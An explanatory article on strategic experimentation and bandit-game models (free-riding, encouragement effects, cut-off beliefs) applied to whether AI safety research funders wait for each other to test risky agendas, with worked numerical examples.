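# Do research funders wait for each other to test risky ideas? Strategic experimentation and AI safety funding

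## Why might funders leave a promising but risky idea untested?

Strategic experimentation is a branch of economic theory about people or organisations who are unsure how good an option is and can learn about it from each other's attempts. If one of them pays for an attempt and all of them see the result, the others learn from it for free, so each has some reason to wait for another to go first. Economists have applied the theory to drug trials, oil exploration and investment in unproven technology. It could apply just as well to research funders, including the foundations, government bodies and companies that fund work on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The theory can't settle whether these funders really do wait for each other, but it can help work out when waiting would be in a funder's interest and what everyone else would lose.

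The choice in question is between research agendas. An agenda is a line of research that a funder can support for years, such as one approach to making AI systems safe. In the simplest version a funder has two of them to choose from. The safe agenda has a known return. The risky agenda is either better than the safe one or worthless, and nobody yet knows which. ("Safe" is the economists' word for a predictable return. An agenda in AI safety can easily be the risky one.)

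### What a test is worth to one funder

Exploration means spending on the risky agenda while its quality is still unknown. The economics papers mostly call this experimentation. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) illustrates the choice with a diner who can return to a favourite restaurant or try one that has just opened. The favourite is the better bet for tonight, but trying the new restaurant would show the diner whether to choose it for the many dinners still to come.

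A test can be worth making even when the test itself loses money, because it improves later choices. Loginova and Taylor (2006) give a small model of this in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*. A seller meets two buyers, one after the other. Suppose each will pay either 100 or only 52. The chance that a buyer will pay 100 is the same both times, but the seller doesn't know it and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Charging both buyers 52 guarantees 104. Charging the first buyer 100 brings in only 50 on average, 2 less than the sure sale, but the seller learns from whether the buyer accepts. If the first buyer accepts, the seller's estimate of the chance rises from one half to two thirds, and charging 100 again brings in about 67 on average. If the first buyer refuses, the estimate falls to one third and the seller goes back to 52. The two cases are equally likely,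 so the second sale brings in about 59 on average, a gain of about 7 over the sure 52, which more than covers the 2 lost on the first sale.

If the lower price were 90 instead, the seller would expect only 67 from trying 100 again, even after a sale at that price, and would therefore charge the second buyer 90 whatever the first one did. The test would be worth nothing, because no result could change the next decision. Similarly, a foundation that will close next year, or one that has already decided to stay with its present grantees, gets little from learning that a new agenda is good. But for a funder that has many years of grants ahead and is willing to change where they go, the information can be worth far more than the test costs.

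A sensible funder may stop testing a risky agenda before it knows whether the agenda works. Each further test gives up the return that the money would have earned on the safe agenda, and after enough failures the remaining chance of success is too small to justify that loss. Loginova and Taylor note that, for this reason, even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never fully learn demand. A single funder with nobody to wait for will therefore sometimes abandon a good agenda, so neglect of a good agenda is by itself weak evidence that funders are waiting for each other.

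### Published results as a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier can't easily stop anyone from using. A published research result fits this definition well. Reading it doesn't use it up, and anyone who can get the paper can act on the result, even though the funder paid the whole cost of the work.

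*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) gives the example of health authorities in different places that can each use an established drug or a new one. The new drug is either much better than the old one or little better than a placebo. Each authority decides what share of its patients get the new drug and sees the others' results. If the drug succeeds in one place, they all adopt it. If it keeps failing in one place, authorities everywhere become more pessimistic about it, which spares them some trials of their own, so reported failures are part of the public good too.

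The second example is a group of oil companies that could each explore an unexplored site. In the model, players affect each other only through what they learn, so one player's success takes nothing away from another's. The example fits this less well because real oil companies may also compete for the same reserves.

Anyone deciding whether to supply a public good typically weighs the full cost against only their own share of the benefit. In research, this leads to free-riding, where funders explore less than is efficient because they can learn from others' exploration without paying for it. The efficient amount is what they would choose if they jointly maximised the sum of their returns.

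### Two funders and one test

Suppose two funders support a safe research agenda and could test a risky one. A funder that runs a test pays its full cost of 1. If the risky agenda is good, the test reveals this, both funders move later grants to it, and each gains 2.5. If it is bad, both stay with the safe agenda and gain nothing. The funders decide once, at the same time, whether to test, and a second test adds nothing to the first. Their best choice depends on their belief, which is the probability they currently assign to the risky agenda being good. The table shows each funder's expected gain, after costs, at beliefs of 30% and 50%.

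| What the funders do | Belief of 30% | Belief of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tests | 0 each | 0 each |
| One tests | −0.25 for the tester, 0.75 for the other | 0.25 for the tester, 1.25 for the other |
| Both test | −0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| They split the cost of one test | 0.25 each | 0.75 each |

At 30%, a test brings each funder an expected gain of 0.75 (30% of 2.5), or 1.5 for the two together. The test costs 1, so it is worth making. But a funder that pays for it alone spends 1 to gain 0.75, which isn't worthwhile whatever the other funder does. Neither tests, and they forgo a joint profit of 0.5. This failure, "nobody is willing", can occur even when neither funder is lazy or mistaken about the odds, and both may regret that the agenda goes untested.

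At 50%, the expected gain is 1.25 for each funder. Either would pay for the test if it were the only funder, since it would still gain 0.25 after paying. But each would gain the full 1.25 if the other paid, so each hopes the other will go first. This is the "everybody waits" case.

How much harm waiting does depends on whether the funders can settle who will test. If it is common knowledge that one of them will, the other waits, and the outcome is efficient but rather unfair. If neither can tell what the other will do, the natural prediction is that each tests with some probability. That probability is one in five, because waiting is then worth a fifth of 1.25, or 0.25, the same as testing, and neither funder has a reason to change its behaviour. The chance that nobody tests is then 64% (0.8 times 0.8), although a lone funder would certainly have tested. Each funder's expected payoff is 0.25,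 the same as it would be alone, so neither benefits from the possibility of learning from the other.

The two failures need different solutions. If no funder is willing to pay for a test, someone has to make it more worthwhile to fund, for instance by sharing the cost. When funders are all waiting for each other, the money is already available, and an agreement about who goes first would be enough.

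A funder is willing to pay for the test alone when it believes the agenda has more than a 40% chance of being good, because 40% of 2.5 is 1, the cost of the test. For the pair together, the test is worthwhile above 20%. Between 20% and 40%, neither funder is willing to pay, and above 40%, each waits for the other. Adding funders widens the range in which nobody is willing to pay. With ten funders, each gaining 2.5 from a good agenda, the test is worthwhile for the group above 4%, but each funder acting for itself would still refuse below 40%.

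Unlike the funders in the example above, real funders can look at this year's results and decide again next year. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) describes a version in which two players take turns and see each other's results. Suppose they believe one more test of the risky option is worth making, but that no further test would be if it failed. If the player whose turn it is passes, the other faces the same belief and makes the test instead. The first player gets the safe option's return and still learns the result. So when funders can try again later, waiting may mostly delay tests rather than prevent them. The paper adds a condition that isn't visible in the example above. A player has this reason to pass only while the risky option's expected immediate return is lower than the safe one's.

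### From slot machines to research grants

The statistician Herbert Robbins introduced the "bandit problem" in the 1950s. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of him (2024), the name refers to an imagined slot machine with two or more arms, each of which pays out at random. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, brought the problem into economics by modelling a firm that must discover what price its market will bear. (Loginova and Taylor's seller with two buyers is a reduced version of this model.) Rothschild's firm learns only from its own sales. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, modelled many players who face the same problem and learn from each other, which makes information a public good and free-riding possible. They had already circulated the argument in a working paper (Bolton and Harris, 1993). In their model, good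 and bad news arrives continuously, and the mathematics is hard. Keller and colleagues (2005) simplified it by letting a single success settle whether the risky option is good, and their version became the standard model. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, survey the later work and acknowledge that these are "abstract models with few direct economic applications".

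To apply the models to research funding, one has to translate their terms.

| Term in the models | Meaning in research funding |
|---|---|
| Player | A funder |
| Arm | An agenda, safe or risky; to pull the arm is to fund the agenda for a while |
| Payoff | Whatever the funder wants from its grants, less what they cost it |
| Breakthrough | A success that only a good agenda can produce and that therefore settles the question |
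| Belief | The probability that funders currently give to the risky agenda being good |
| Experimentation | Exploration |

"Player" and "arm" fit research funding fairly well, though a funder relies on others to do the research. "Payoff" is harder to apply. An oil company can count its revenue, but a foundation that pays for AI safety research wants something like a lower chance of disaster, and it may never find out how much its funding reduced that chance. "Breakthrough" probably fits worst. A patient recovers or doesn't, whereas a research team may publish an apparent success that other teams can't reproduce on a larger system. The standard model rules out such false alarms by assuming that a bad agenda never produces a success. In the model, each period of funding without a breakthrough slightly lowers the funders' belief that the agenda is good, and after enough of these periods they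 give up.

### What the models take for granted

Keller and colleagues' model also makes three assumptions about the relationship between players, all of which the two-funder example shares. One is that results are public, so every player sees what the others try and how it turns out, and they always hold the same belief. Funders have less complete information. A foundation may announce a grant but never report that the project failed, and a company may keep a useful result to itself. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that people often see only part of this information, as when firms observe each other's profits but not their techniques, or co-authors see each other's output but not the effort behind it.

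Another assumption is that the risky agenda is equally good for every funder, which is why one funder's breakthrough is such valuable news to the rest. Drugs come close to meeting this assumption, since a medicine that cures patients in one country will mostly cure them in another. Research agendas may not, because an approach can work for one team, or on one company's AI systems, and fail elsewhere. In that case, a second funder can't simply adopt the first one's conclusion.

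The remaining assumption is that returns are private, meaning that each player counts only its own gains and costs. (Renault and colleagues use "private payoffs" differently, for outcomes that other players can't see.) The assumption is natural for oil companies but much less obviously true of charitable funders. In the example at 30%, the test doesn't happen because the funder that would pay for it ignores the 0.75 that the other would gain. A foundation that cared about the other's gain as much as its own would compare a total gain of 1.5 with a cost of 1, and would pay for the test.

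## How much exploration is lost when funders decide separately?

The two funders in the earlier example made one decision about one test. Funders who can spend a little, look at the results and decide again can lose exploration in two ways, by giving up too soon and by exploring too slowly before that. The model of Keller and colleagues, which makes the three assumptions about funders described above, lets us calculate each loss separately. *Bandits in the lab* (2021), a laboratory study of free-riding, uses the same model because its set-up is simpler than that of rival models. The study mentions research and development races between firms among the model's many later applications.

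### Four funders and one uncertain agenda

Each funder has the same budget, which it spends continuously. At every moment it chooses what share to spend on the risky agenda, and it spends the rest on the safe one. The risky agenda never returns anything if it is bad, but if it is good it produces breakthroughs at random moments. Each breakthrough is valuable and also proves that the agenda is good.

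The table gives the model's symbols and an illustrative value for each.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of funders | 4 |
| s | Yearly return on a full budget spent on the safe agenda | 1 |
| g | Average yearly return on a full budget spent on the risky agenda, if it is good | 3 |
| λ | Breakthroughs a year from one full budget, if the agenda is good | 0.2 |
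| r | Discount rate, or how much less a return is worth for each year's delay | 0.05 |
| μ | r divided by λ | 0.25 |
| p | Belief that the risky agenda is good | 30% at the start |

With these values, one funder that put its whole budget into a good agenda would wait an average of five years for the first breakthrough. Each breakthrough is worth 15, so a rate of 0.2 a year gives an average return of 3 a year. The ratio μ measures how impatient the funders are relative to how quickly they can learn. All results for this example, here and below, are calculated from Keller and colleagues' formulas and don't appear in their paper.

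At a belief of 30%, a year's budget spent on the risky agenda returns 0.9 on average (30% of 3), while the safe agenda would return 1. A funder that considered only the current year would therefore not fund the risky agenda until its belief reached one third (s/g). Below that belief, exploration is an investment. At 30%, it returns 0.1 less per budget-year than the safe agenda, and the gap grows as the belief falls.

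### How belief falls while nothing happens

Let K be the funders' total spending on the risky agenda at a given moment, measured in full budgets, so that K is 4 when all four put everything into it. Over a very short time dt, a good agenda produces a breakthrough with probability Kλdt, and a bad one never does. If no breakthrough comes, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence) gives a new belief of

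p(1 − Kλdt) / (1 − pKλdt).

The top line is the probability that the agenda is good and has produced nothing in that time. The bottom line is the total probability of seeing nothing. Subtracting the old belief p, and dropping terms too small to matter, leaves the change in belief:

dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt.

Until there is a breakthrough, the odds against the agenda, (1 − p)/p, grow at the constant rate Kλ. In the example they start at 7 to 3, and each full budget spent for a year without a breakthrough multiplies them by about 1.22. After such a year, the belief would fall from 30% to 26% with one funder exploring alone, and to 16% with four. A breakthrough at any point immediately raises it to 100%.

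So the belief at any date depends only on how much the funders have spent on exploration in total. It makes no difference who spent it, or how fast. This is why Keller and colleagues distinguish the amount of exploration, which is the total spent before giving up, from its intensity, which is the rate K at which the funders spend it. If they give up at some cut-off belief, the amount is

ln(odds against at the cut-off ÷ odds against at the start) / λ,

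where ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is a funder-year, meaning one funder's full budget for one year.

### When to give up

Renault and colleagues describe a lone player's cut-off as the belief at which the player is indifferent between exploring one last time and choosing the safe option forever, which is enough to derive the formula.

Suppose a lone funder is about to stop. A little more exploration costs it s − gp per year, the difference between the safe return and what it expects from the risky agenda today. In exchange it has a chance of λp per year of a breakthrough, after which it would earn g instead of s forever. A permanent gain of g − s a year is worth (g − s)/r today. If no breakthrough comes, the funder stops, which it was about to do anyway. It should therefore go on as long as

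λp(g − s)/r is greater than s − gp.

For a group that maximises its joint return, the cost of one more unit of exploration is the same, but a breakthrough raises the return of all N funders, so the benefit is N times as large. Another way to put this is that the group weighs each member's benefit against 1/N of the cost, while a funder acting for itself weighs the same benefit against the whole cost. Multiplying the left side by N and solving for the belief at which the two sides are equal gives the group's cut-off:

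p_N = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs].

Setting N to 1 gives the lone funder's cut-off, p_1. In the example, p_1 is 9.1% and p_4 is 2.9%. At 9.1%, a funder that spent its full budget for one more year would forgo 0.73 in returns and get an equal expected benefit. The other three funders would together gain another 2.18 from the same spending, but the funder doesn't count that gain when deciding.

The group should also explore at full speed until it stops. Each extra budget adds the same cost and benefit as the one before it, so if one is worth spending, all four are. In the efficient benchmark, all four funders spend their whole budgets on the risky agenda until they have a breakthrough or the belief reaches 2.9%. Without a breakthrough, this takes three years and four months and uses 13.4 funder-years, compared with 7.3 if exploration stops at 9.1%.

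The missing 6.1 funder-years matter only if the agenda is good. The chance that a good agenda produces nothing during A funder-years of exploration is e^(−λA). If exploration continues until the cut-off, this equals the starting odds against the agenda being good divided by the odds against at the cut-off. Funders who decide separately stop at 9.1% and abandon a good agenda 23% of the time. Under the efficient policy, they stop at 2.9% and abandon a good agenda 7% of the time. But the efficient policy also spends nearly twice as much on the agenda when it is worthless, which has a 70% probability at the starting belief.

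### Why funders slow down before they stop

It isn't obvious that four separate funders would stop at the lone funder's cut-off, since together they have four times as much money. To find out whether they would, Keller and colleagues look for Markov equilibria. In a Markov equilibrium, each funder's choice depends only on the current belief, not on who did what before, and no funder could do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs.

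There is exactly one such equilibrium in which all the funders behave alike, and in it they stop at p_1 however many of them there are. The amount of exploration is therefore the same for two funders, or for fifty, as for one. No funder goes below p_1, because at that point the only reason to continue is the benefit to others. (In the earlier model of Bolton and Harris, the presence of other funders does push exploration below the lone cut-off, through what they called the encouragement effect.)

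The funders also slow down well before they stop. Suppose the belief is 20%. If the other three funders were spending their whole budgets on the risky agenda, the fourth would do better to wait, since it would soon learn the answer without funding the agenda itself. But if the other three were all waiting, the fourth would want to explore, because 20% is well above its own cut-off. So funders who behave alike can't all explore fully or all wait. Each divides its budget between the agendas, at a split that leaves every funder indifferent between spending slightly more and slightly less on the risky one.

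That condition determines how much they spend. If W is a funder's expected return in this equilibrium, averaged over time with later years discounted, the other funders' combined spending on the risky agenda must equal

(W − s) / (s − gp).

Keller and colleagues also give a formula for W. Between p_1 and the belief at which the funders start to divide their budgets,

W = s + μs[Ω₁(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − p_1)) − (1 − p) ln(Ω₁/Ω)],

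where Ω is the odds against the agenda at the current belief and Ω₁ the odds against it at p_1. At 20% in the example, Ω is 4 and Ω₁ is 10, so W is about 1.117. The return forgone by exploring, s − gp, is 0.4. Dividing 0.117 by 0.4 gives 0.29, so any three of the funders together spend 0.29 of one budget, which is a little under 10% of a budget each. The total for all four is 0.39.

The table compares this with what one funder would do with nobody else to learn from, and with the efficient total.

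| Belief | Four funders jointly | One funder alone | Four funders separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 15% | 4 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

*Total spending on the risky agenda, in full budgets, while no breakthrough has come.*

When the belief is at 30%, the four separate funders still put everything into the risky agenda. They do so for only about four days, until the belief falls to 29.8%, and then begin to hold back. Below about 24%, the four together explore more slowly than one funder would alone.

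The loss grows with the number of funders. At a given belief, all the funders but one together spend the same amount however many there are, as Keller and colleagues point out in a 2003 version of their paper. At a belief of 20%, that amount is 0.29 of a budget, so total spending is 0.58 of a budget with two funders, 0.39 with four, and 0.32 with ten. Each new funder brings a full budget, but the total still falls because the others cut back by more than the new funder spends.

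Without a breakthrough, the four funders take about three years to lower their belief that the agenda is good to 20% when they decide separately, and eight months when they decide jointly. Lowering it to 15% takes about 12 years separately, 13 months jointly, and four and a half years for one funder alone. If the agenda is good, the chance of a breakthrough within three years is about 42% when they decide separately and 91% when they decide jointly.

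The 2003 version shows that spending falls so fast near the cut-off that the belief approaches 9.1% without ever reaching it. In this equilibrium, the 23% chance of missing a good agenda is therefore the chance that funding dwindles before the agenda produces a result, without anyone deciding to stop. Keller and colleagues compare this to co-authors who spend less and less time on a joint paper once their initial enthusiasm has gone, without withdrawing from it.

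Free-riding also lowers returns. If every funder stayed with the safe agenda, each would earn 1 a year. Starting from a belief of 30%, a lone funder that explores optimally can expect an average of 1.29. Four funders can expect 1.32 each if they decide separately and 1.46 each if they decide jointly, so free-riding loses them about 30% of the gain that exploration could bring. A lone funder would gain 0.17 from joining three others if all four cooperated, but only 0.03 if they decided separately.

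### Pioneers and free-riders

Some of this slowness comes from requiring every funder to behave alike. If the funders can settle on different roles, one can be the pioneer and explore with its whole budget while the others wait. At a belief of 20%, total spending is then 1 instead of 0.39. Keller and colleagues examine equilibria of this kind, in which each funder puts its whole budget into one agenda at a time.

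One might expect a simple division in which funder A explores until the belief falls to some point and then stops for good, leaving funder B to carry on alone. Each would then have its own cut-off, as a lone funder does. But Keller and colleagues show that no equilibrium has every player using a simple cut-off. If B is going to do the last stretch alone, B will bear the cost and A will enjoy the results. So A would like that stretch to begin sooner, and is willing to explore in order to bring the belief down to it. B is in no hurry to start and would rather let A explore first. Around the point where A was supposed to stop, A therefore wants to keep going, and it is B that wants to pause. (A cut-off that both share fails too, because just above it each would pass, like Renault and colleagues' turn-taking players.)

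The funders therefore have to swap roles at least once. With two funders and the values of the running example, the most unequal equilibrium runs as follows if no breakthrough comes:

| Belief | Who explores | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 26% | Both | 6 months |
| 26% to 23.7% | A alone | 7 months |
| 23.7% to 9.1% | B alone | 5 years 8 months |
| Below 9.1% | Neither | |

B free-rides briefly and then pays for almost all the remaining exploration. At the outset, A can expect an average return of 1.40 a year and B 1.31. If they both divided their budgets as described above, each could expect 1.32. The unequal arrangement is better for the pair but slightly worse for B, so B has a reason to refuse the role. A gets more than the 1.38 that each would get from full cooperation, which would require A to keep exploring.

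Keller and colleagues prove two general results about these arrangements, which hold as long as the funders swap roles a limited number of times. First, the more evenly the funders share the costly stretches, the longer several of them are willing to explore at once, and the higher their total return. Second, even the most unequal arrangement gives a higher total return than behaving alike, over the range of beliefs in which funders who behave alike would divide their budgets. The 2003 version explains the second result as a coordination problem. It treats dividing a budget as equivalent to choosing an agenda at random, and funders who choose at random will sometimes all wait at once. The same could happen in the example of two funders and one test, where each tested with a probability of one in five.

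However the funders share the work, they still stop exploring when their belief falls to 9.1%. If they swap roles a limited number of times, one of them has to be the last to explore. That funder knows nobody will follow, so it faces the same choice as a funder on its own and gives up at the same belief. Swapping roles this way can speed up exploration but can't increase the total amount.

### Can taking turns add to the total?

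In the mathematical model, the funders can get round this by taking turns once the belief falls below 9.1%, with turns that shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. No funder then takes the last turn. Each turn is worth taking because it requires little from the pioneer and the other funders will take their own turns afterwards. The funders don't need to threaten each other, because if one skips its turn, the belief doesn't fall and the others don't start theirs. Keller and colleagues show that the funders can bring the belief as close as they like to the efficient cut-off this way. In the running example, they would carry out nearly all of the missing 6.1 funder-years of exploration. But because only one funder explores at a time, this would take about six years, compared with a year and a half if all four worked together.

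This doesn't look like a useful model for real funders, because the turns must eventually last less than a day, then less than a second, and so on. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, call such equilibria "continuous-time quirks" and point out that they have no equivalent when players can change their actions only at fixed intervals. Foundations make grants in rounds months apart, so there would be a last round, and the argument about the last funder to explore would apply again.

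When funders decide at intervals, it is very hard for them to keep exploring past the lone funder's cut-off. Renault and colleagues show that in every Nash equilibrium (any stable pattern, including those in which players respond to who did what before), their turn-taking players make exactly as many unsuccessful tests as one player would alone. In an earlier paper also called *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) find that exploration stops at the lone player's threshold even if a mediator helps the players coordinate. The funders could meet every month and agree on everything in each one's own interest, and they would still give up at 9.1%.

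The prediction that exploration will be slow is much less certain. Renault and colleagues' version also has an equilibrium in which the players make all their tests one after another, without delay, and then stop. Hörner and colleagues find that funders who can punish each other by ceasing to explore can keep up nearly full intensity until the point where a lone funder would stop, though not beyond it if a single breakthrough settles the question. So the model firmly predicts the amount of exploration, but the intensity depends on which equilibrium the funders reach.

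The two failures in the earlier example occur here at different beliefs. At beliefs between 2.9% and 9.1%, no funder is willing to pay. Above 9.1%, the loss comes from funders waiting for each other, so only in that range would an agreement about whose turn it is help.

### What determines the size of the loss

The formulas give a short expression for how much more often separate funders abandon a good agenda. At the group's cut-off, the odds against the agenda are

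(μ + N)(g − s) / (μs).

At the lone funder's cut-off they are the same with 1 in place of N. The chance of abandoning a good agenda is the odds against it at the start divided by the odds against it at the cut-off. When one divides the chance for separate funders by the chance for the group, the starting odds cancel, and so do s and g. What remains is

(μ + N) / (μ + 1).

In the example this is 4.25/1.25, or 3.4, which is the ratio of 23% to 7%. The result follows from Keller and colleagues' cut-offs, though they don't state it. The ratio doesn't depend on s, g or the starting belief, which is convenient because research funders probably know least about these. To calculate it, they need only know how many funders there are, how patient they are and how quickly a good agenda would show results.

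The ratio applies only if the starting belief is above the lone funder's cut-off. If it is lower, funders who decide separately never start exploring. At a starting belief of 5%, the four funders in the example would always miss a good agenda if they decided separately. If they decided jointly, they would explore it for 2.9 funder-years and miss it 56% of the time.

Changing the number of funders, with everything else as before, gives these results:

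| Number of funders | Joint cut-off | Joint amount, in funder-years | Chance of abandoning a good agenda, jointly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 7.3 | 23% | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 10.2 | 13% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.9% | 13.4 | 7% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 17.8 | 3% | 8.2 |

The first row applies to funders who decide separately, however many there are. They abandon good agendas no more often when there are more of them. The ratio grows because a larger group could do much better by deciding together. Ten separate funders are as likely as two to find a good agenda eventually, so the 8.2 does not mean that they are worse at finding one, although ten who all behave alike will take longer over most of the range.

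The effect of testing speed is less obvious. The next table varies only how long it takes to find out that an agenda is good, with four funders, a 5% discount rate and the same average returns throughout.

| Average wait for one funder's first breakthrough | Chance of abandoning a good agenda, separately | Chance of abandoning a good agenda, jointly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 1% | 3.9 |
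| 5 years | 23% | 7% | 3.4 |
| 20 years | 58% | 23% | 2.5 |
| 50 years | 83% | 45% | 1.9 |

The ratio approaches the number of funders as testing gets faster, and 1 as it gets slower. With very slow tests, information arrives too late to be worth much, so the group and the lone funder both stop soon after the risky agenda is no longer worth funding for its direct results alone, at a belief not far below one third.

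Deciding separately rather than jointly raises the chance of missing a good agenda by about 4 percentage points when the average wait is one year, and by 38 points when it is 50 years. The ratio between the two chances is largest when tests are quick, but funders rarely miss a good agenda in that case, so even a fourfold increase leaves the chance small. If the model is roughly right, free-riding most harms agendas that need decades of work before anyone can tell whether they are good.

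The 20-year row also applies to four small funders whose budgets add up to one of the original ones, since a funder with a quarter of the budget produces breakthroughs a quarter as often. If the four decide jointly, they behave exactly like that single funder and abandon a good agenda 23% of the time. If they decide separately, they stop at a belief of 20% and abandon it 58% of the time. The total budget is the same in both cases, so all of the loss here comes from dividing it among funders who each count only their own returns. This doesn't show that one large funder is better than four small ones, because all funders in the model start with the same belief, so a second funder can never recognize a good agenda that the first has misjudged.

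## Can one funder's exploration lead others to explore more?

In the model with conclusive breakthroughs, funders who decide separately stop exploring at the same belief as a lone funder would, however many of them there are. In Bolton and Harris's earlier model, players free-ride, but each also has a reason to explore at beliefs where it would have given up alone. If its results are good, the others will explore more, and it will learn from them sooner. Bolton and Harris called this the encouragement effect. Whether it occurs, and how much exploration it adds, depends largely on the kind of evidence the risky agenda produces.

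### When evidence arrives as a noisy stream

In Bolton and Harris's model, the risky agenda yields a return at every moment rather than through breakthroughs. The return is a constant average plus random noise. The average is higher if the agenda is good, but the noise hides the difference for a long time.

In the running example, a full budget spent on the risky agenda returns an average of 3 a year if the agenda is good and 0 if it is bad. Suppose noise gives each year's return a standard deviation of about 5.3. A return of 2 would then be only slightly more likely from a good agenda than from a bad one, so it would raise a funder's belief that the agenda is good from 30% to only 31%.

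The signal-to-noise ratio, ρ, measures how quickly funders learn. It is the squared difference between the two possible averages divided by the variance of the noise, which here is 9/28.1, or 0.32. If total spending on the risky agenda is K budgets, then over a short time dt the belief changes by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

p(1 − p)√(Kρdt).

So the belief drifts up and down in small steps, whereas with conclusive breakthroughs it slides downwards until it suddenly jumps to 100%.

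Hörner and colleagues give formulas that cover both models. The cut-off for N funders acting jointly has the same form as before, except that the ratio μ/N gives way to the positive number x that solves

ρx(x + 1)/2 = r/N.

For one funder, x is 0.25 and the cut-off is 9.1%, the same as in the example with breakthroughs. For four funders acting jointly, the cut-off is 3.3%.

If the four decide separately and behave alike, there is again one Markov equilibrium, in which they slow down before they stop. Solving its equations for this example gives a stopping belief of 8.0%. That is lower than the lone funder's 9.1%, so there is an encouragement effect, but it adds very little spending. At a belief of 9%, where a lone funder would spend nothing, the four together spend less than 0.5% of one funder's budget.

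### What a pioneer needs from the others

In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) set out two conditions for the encouragement effect. The pioneer's exploration must make the others more likely to explore later, and their later exploration must benefit the pioneer.

Conclusive breakthroughs satisfy the first condition but not the second. A pioneer's breakthrough brings every other funder to the agenda. But by then the pioneer knows that the agenda is good and will fund it forever, so it has nothing left to learn from the others. A breakthrough is therefore worth as much to the pioneer as to a lone funder, and both give up at the same belief.

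Keller and Rady change one assumption. In their model, a bad agenda also produces successes, only less often, so a success is suggestive without being conclusive. Suppose that in the running example a good agenda still produces a success every five years for each full budget, and that a bad one produces a success every 20 years. Each success still returns 15, so the bad agenda is no longer worthless and returns 0.75 a year, compared with 1 from the safe agenda. (The figures for this version follow from the paper's formulas and don't appear in it.)

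A success now multiplies the odds in favour of the agenda by four. Consider a lone funder whose belief has fallen to 4%:

- Spending its full budget on the risky agenda would return 0.84 a year, which is 0.16 less than the safe agenda.
- It has a 5.6% chance per year of a success, which would raise its belief from 4% to 14%.
- At 14%, it could expect an average return of 1.143 a year, or 0.143 more than the safe agenda. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 2.86 today.
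- 5.6% of 2.86 is 0.16, which is exactly what exploring costs.

So the lone funder stops at 4%. Suppose there are three others who have also reached 4%. If one of the four has a success, all of them will put their full budgets into the agenda, because 14% is high enough even when they decide separately. The agenda is still probably bad, so the pioneer can learn a lot from the other three. It can now expect an average return of about 1.169 after a success. The gain is worth 3.38 today, and 5.6% of that is 0.19. This is more than 0.16, so the pioneer keeps going.

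The argument doesn't depend on the funders behaving alike. Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov equilibrium of their model, at least one player explores below the lone player's cut-off. Bolton and Harris had shown this only for the equilibrium in which all the players behave alike.

All these equilibria are still inefficient, because each funder weighs only its own benefit against the whole cost of exploring. In the example, the joint cut-off is 1.5%, but the cut-off for four funders who behave alike is 3.7%. Starting at 30% and never having a success, a lone funder would explore for 15.5 funder-years and the group acting jointly for 22.1. The encouragement effect adds only about half a funder-year to the lone funder's amount, and less in practice, because the funders again never quite reach their cut-off.

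Suggestive evidence does help with the problem of who should go last. In the earlier example of two funders swapping roles, funder B did slightly worse than if both had behaved alike. Keller and Rady show that with suggestive successes, every player can do better than by behaving alike if they swap roles often enough, and the number of turns can be finite. Promising the last explorer a larger reward after a success extends the range of beliefs at which it will explore. In their two-player examples, however, this also makes one player drop out sooner at higher beliefs.

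### Free-riding without encouragement

The second condition can also fail because of how funders value the future. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020), players don't discount the future. They minimise the total shortfall between their returns and what they would have earned had they known the truth from the start. They also receive a little free information from outside, so they eventually learn the truth whatever they do.

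Because players don't mind when information arrives, there is no encouragement effect, whatever the evidence looks like. What remains is free-riding, and it has a simple formula. Let f be the return that a funder would expect if it were about to learn whether the agenda is good, and m the return that it expects from the risky agenda today. Its incentive to explore is

I = (f − s) / (s − m).

The top line is what full information would add to the safe return, and the bottom line is what exploring costs now. If the outside information is equivalent to k₀ budgets of exploration, each of N funders spends

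(I − k₀) / (N − 1)

of its budget on the risky agenda. It spends nothing if this is negative and everything if it is more than 1, or if m is at least s.

With the original returns of 3, 1 and 0, and a belief of 20%, f is 1.4 and m is 0.6, so I is 1. If k₀ is 0.1, two funders spend 0.9 of a budget each, four spend 0.3 each and ten spend 0.1 each. Total spending falls from 1.8 budgets to 1.2 and then to 1. The funders stop when their belief falls to 4.3%, regardless of how many funders there are.

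The result is the same whether information arrives as a noisy stream, as conclusive breakthroughs or as a mixture of the two, so it isolates the effect of free-riding. It also shows that funders free-ride on outside information, since each spends less as k₀ rises.

### When research opens up further research

All these models have one risky agenda, and once the funders know whether it is good, they have nothing more to find. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, examines research that can continue indefinitely. Possible technologies lie along a line, and their quality varies randomly along it. Exploring extends the range of known technologies, which anyone can use. Exploiting means using the best technology found so far, which brings a private return. Exploring brings no return until someone exploits the results.

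The players decide whether to continue based on the gap between the best technology they have and the latest one they have tried. After a run of disappointing results, the gap is large and finding something better will take a lot of exploration. A lone player gives up when the gap reaches a certain size. In every Markov equilibrium, at least one member of a group continues past that point, hoping for a success that would lead the others to resume exploring. Li also shows that nobody free-rides all the time, because a player that never explored would want to start when the others gave up.

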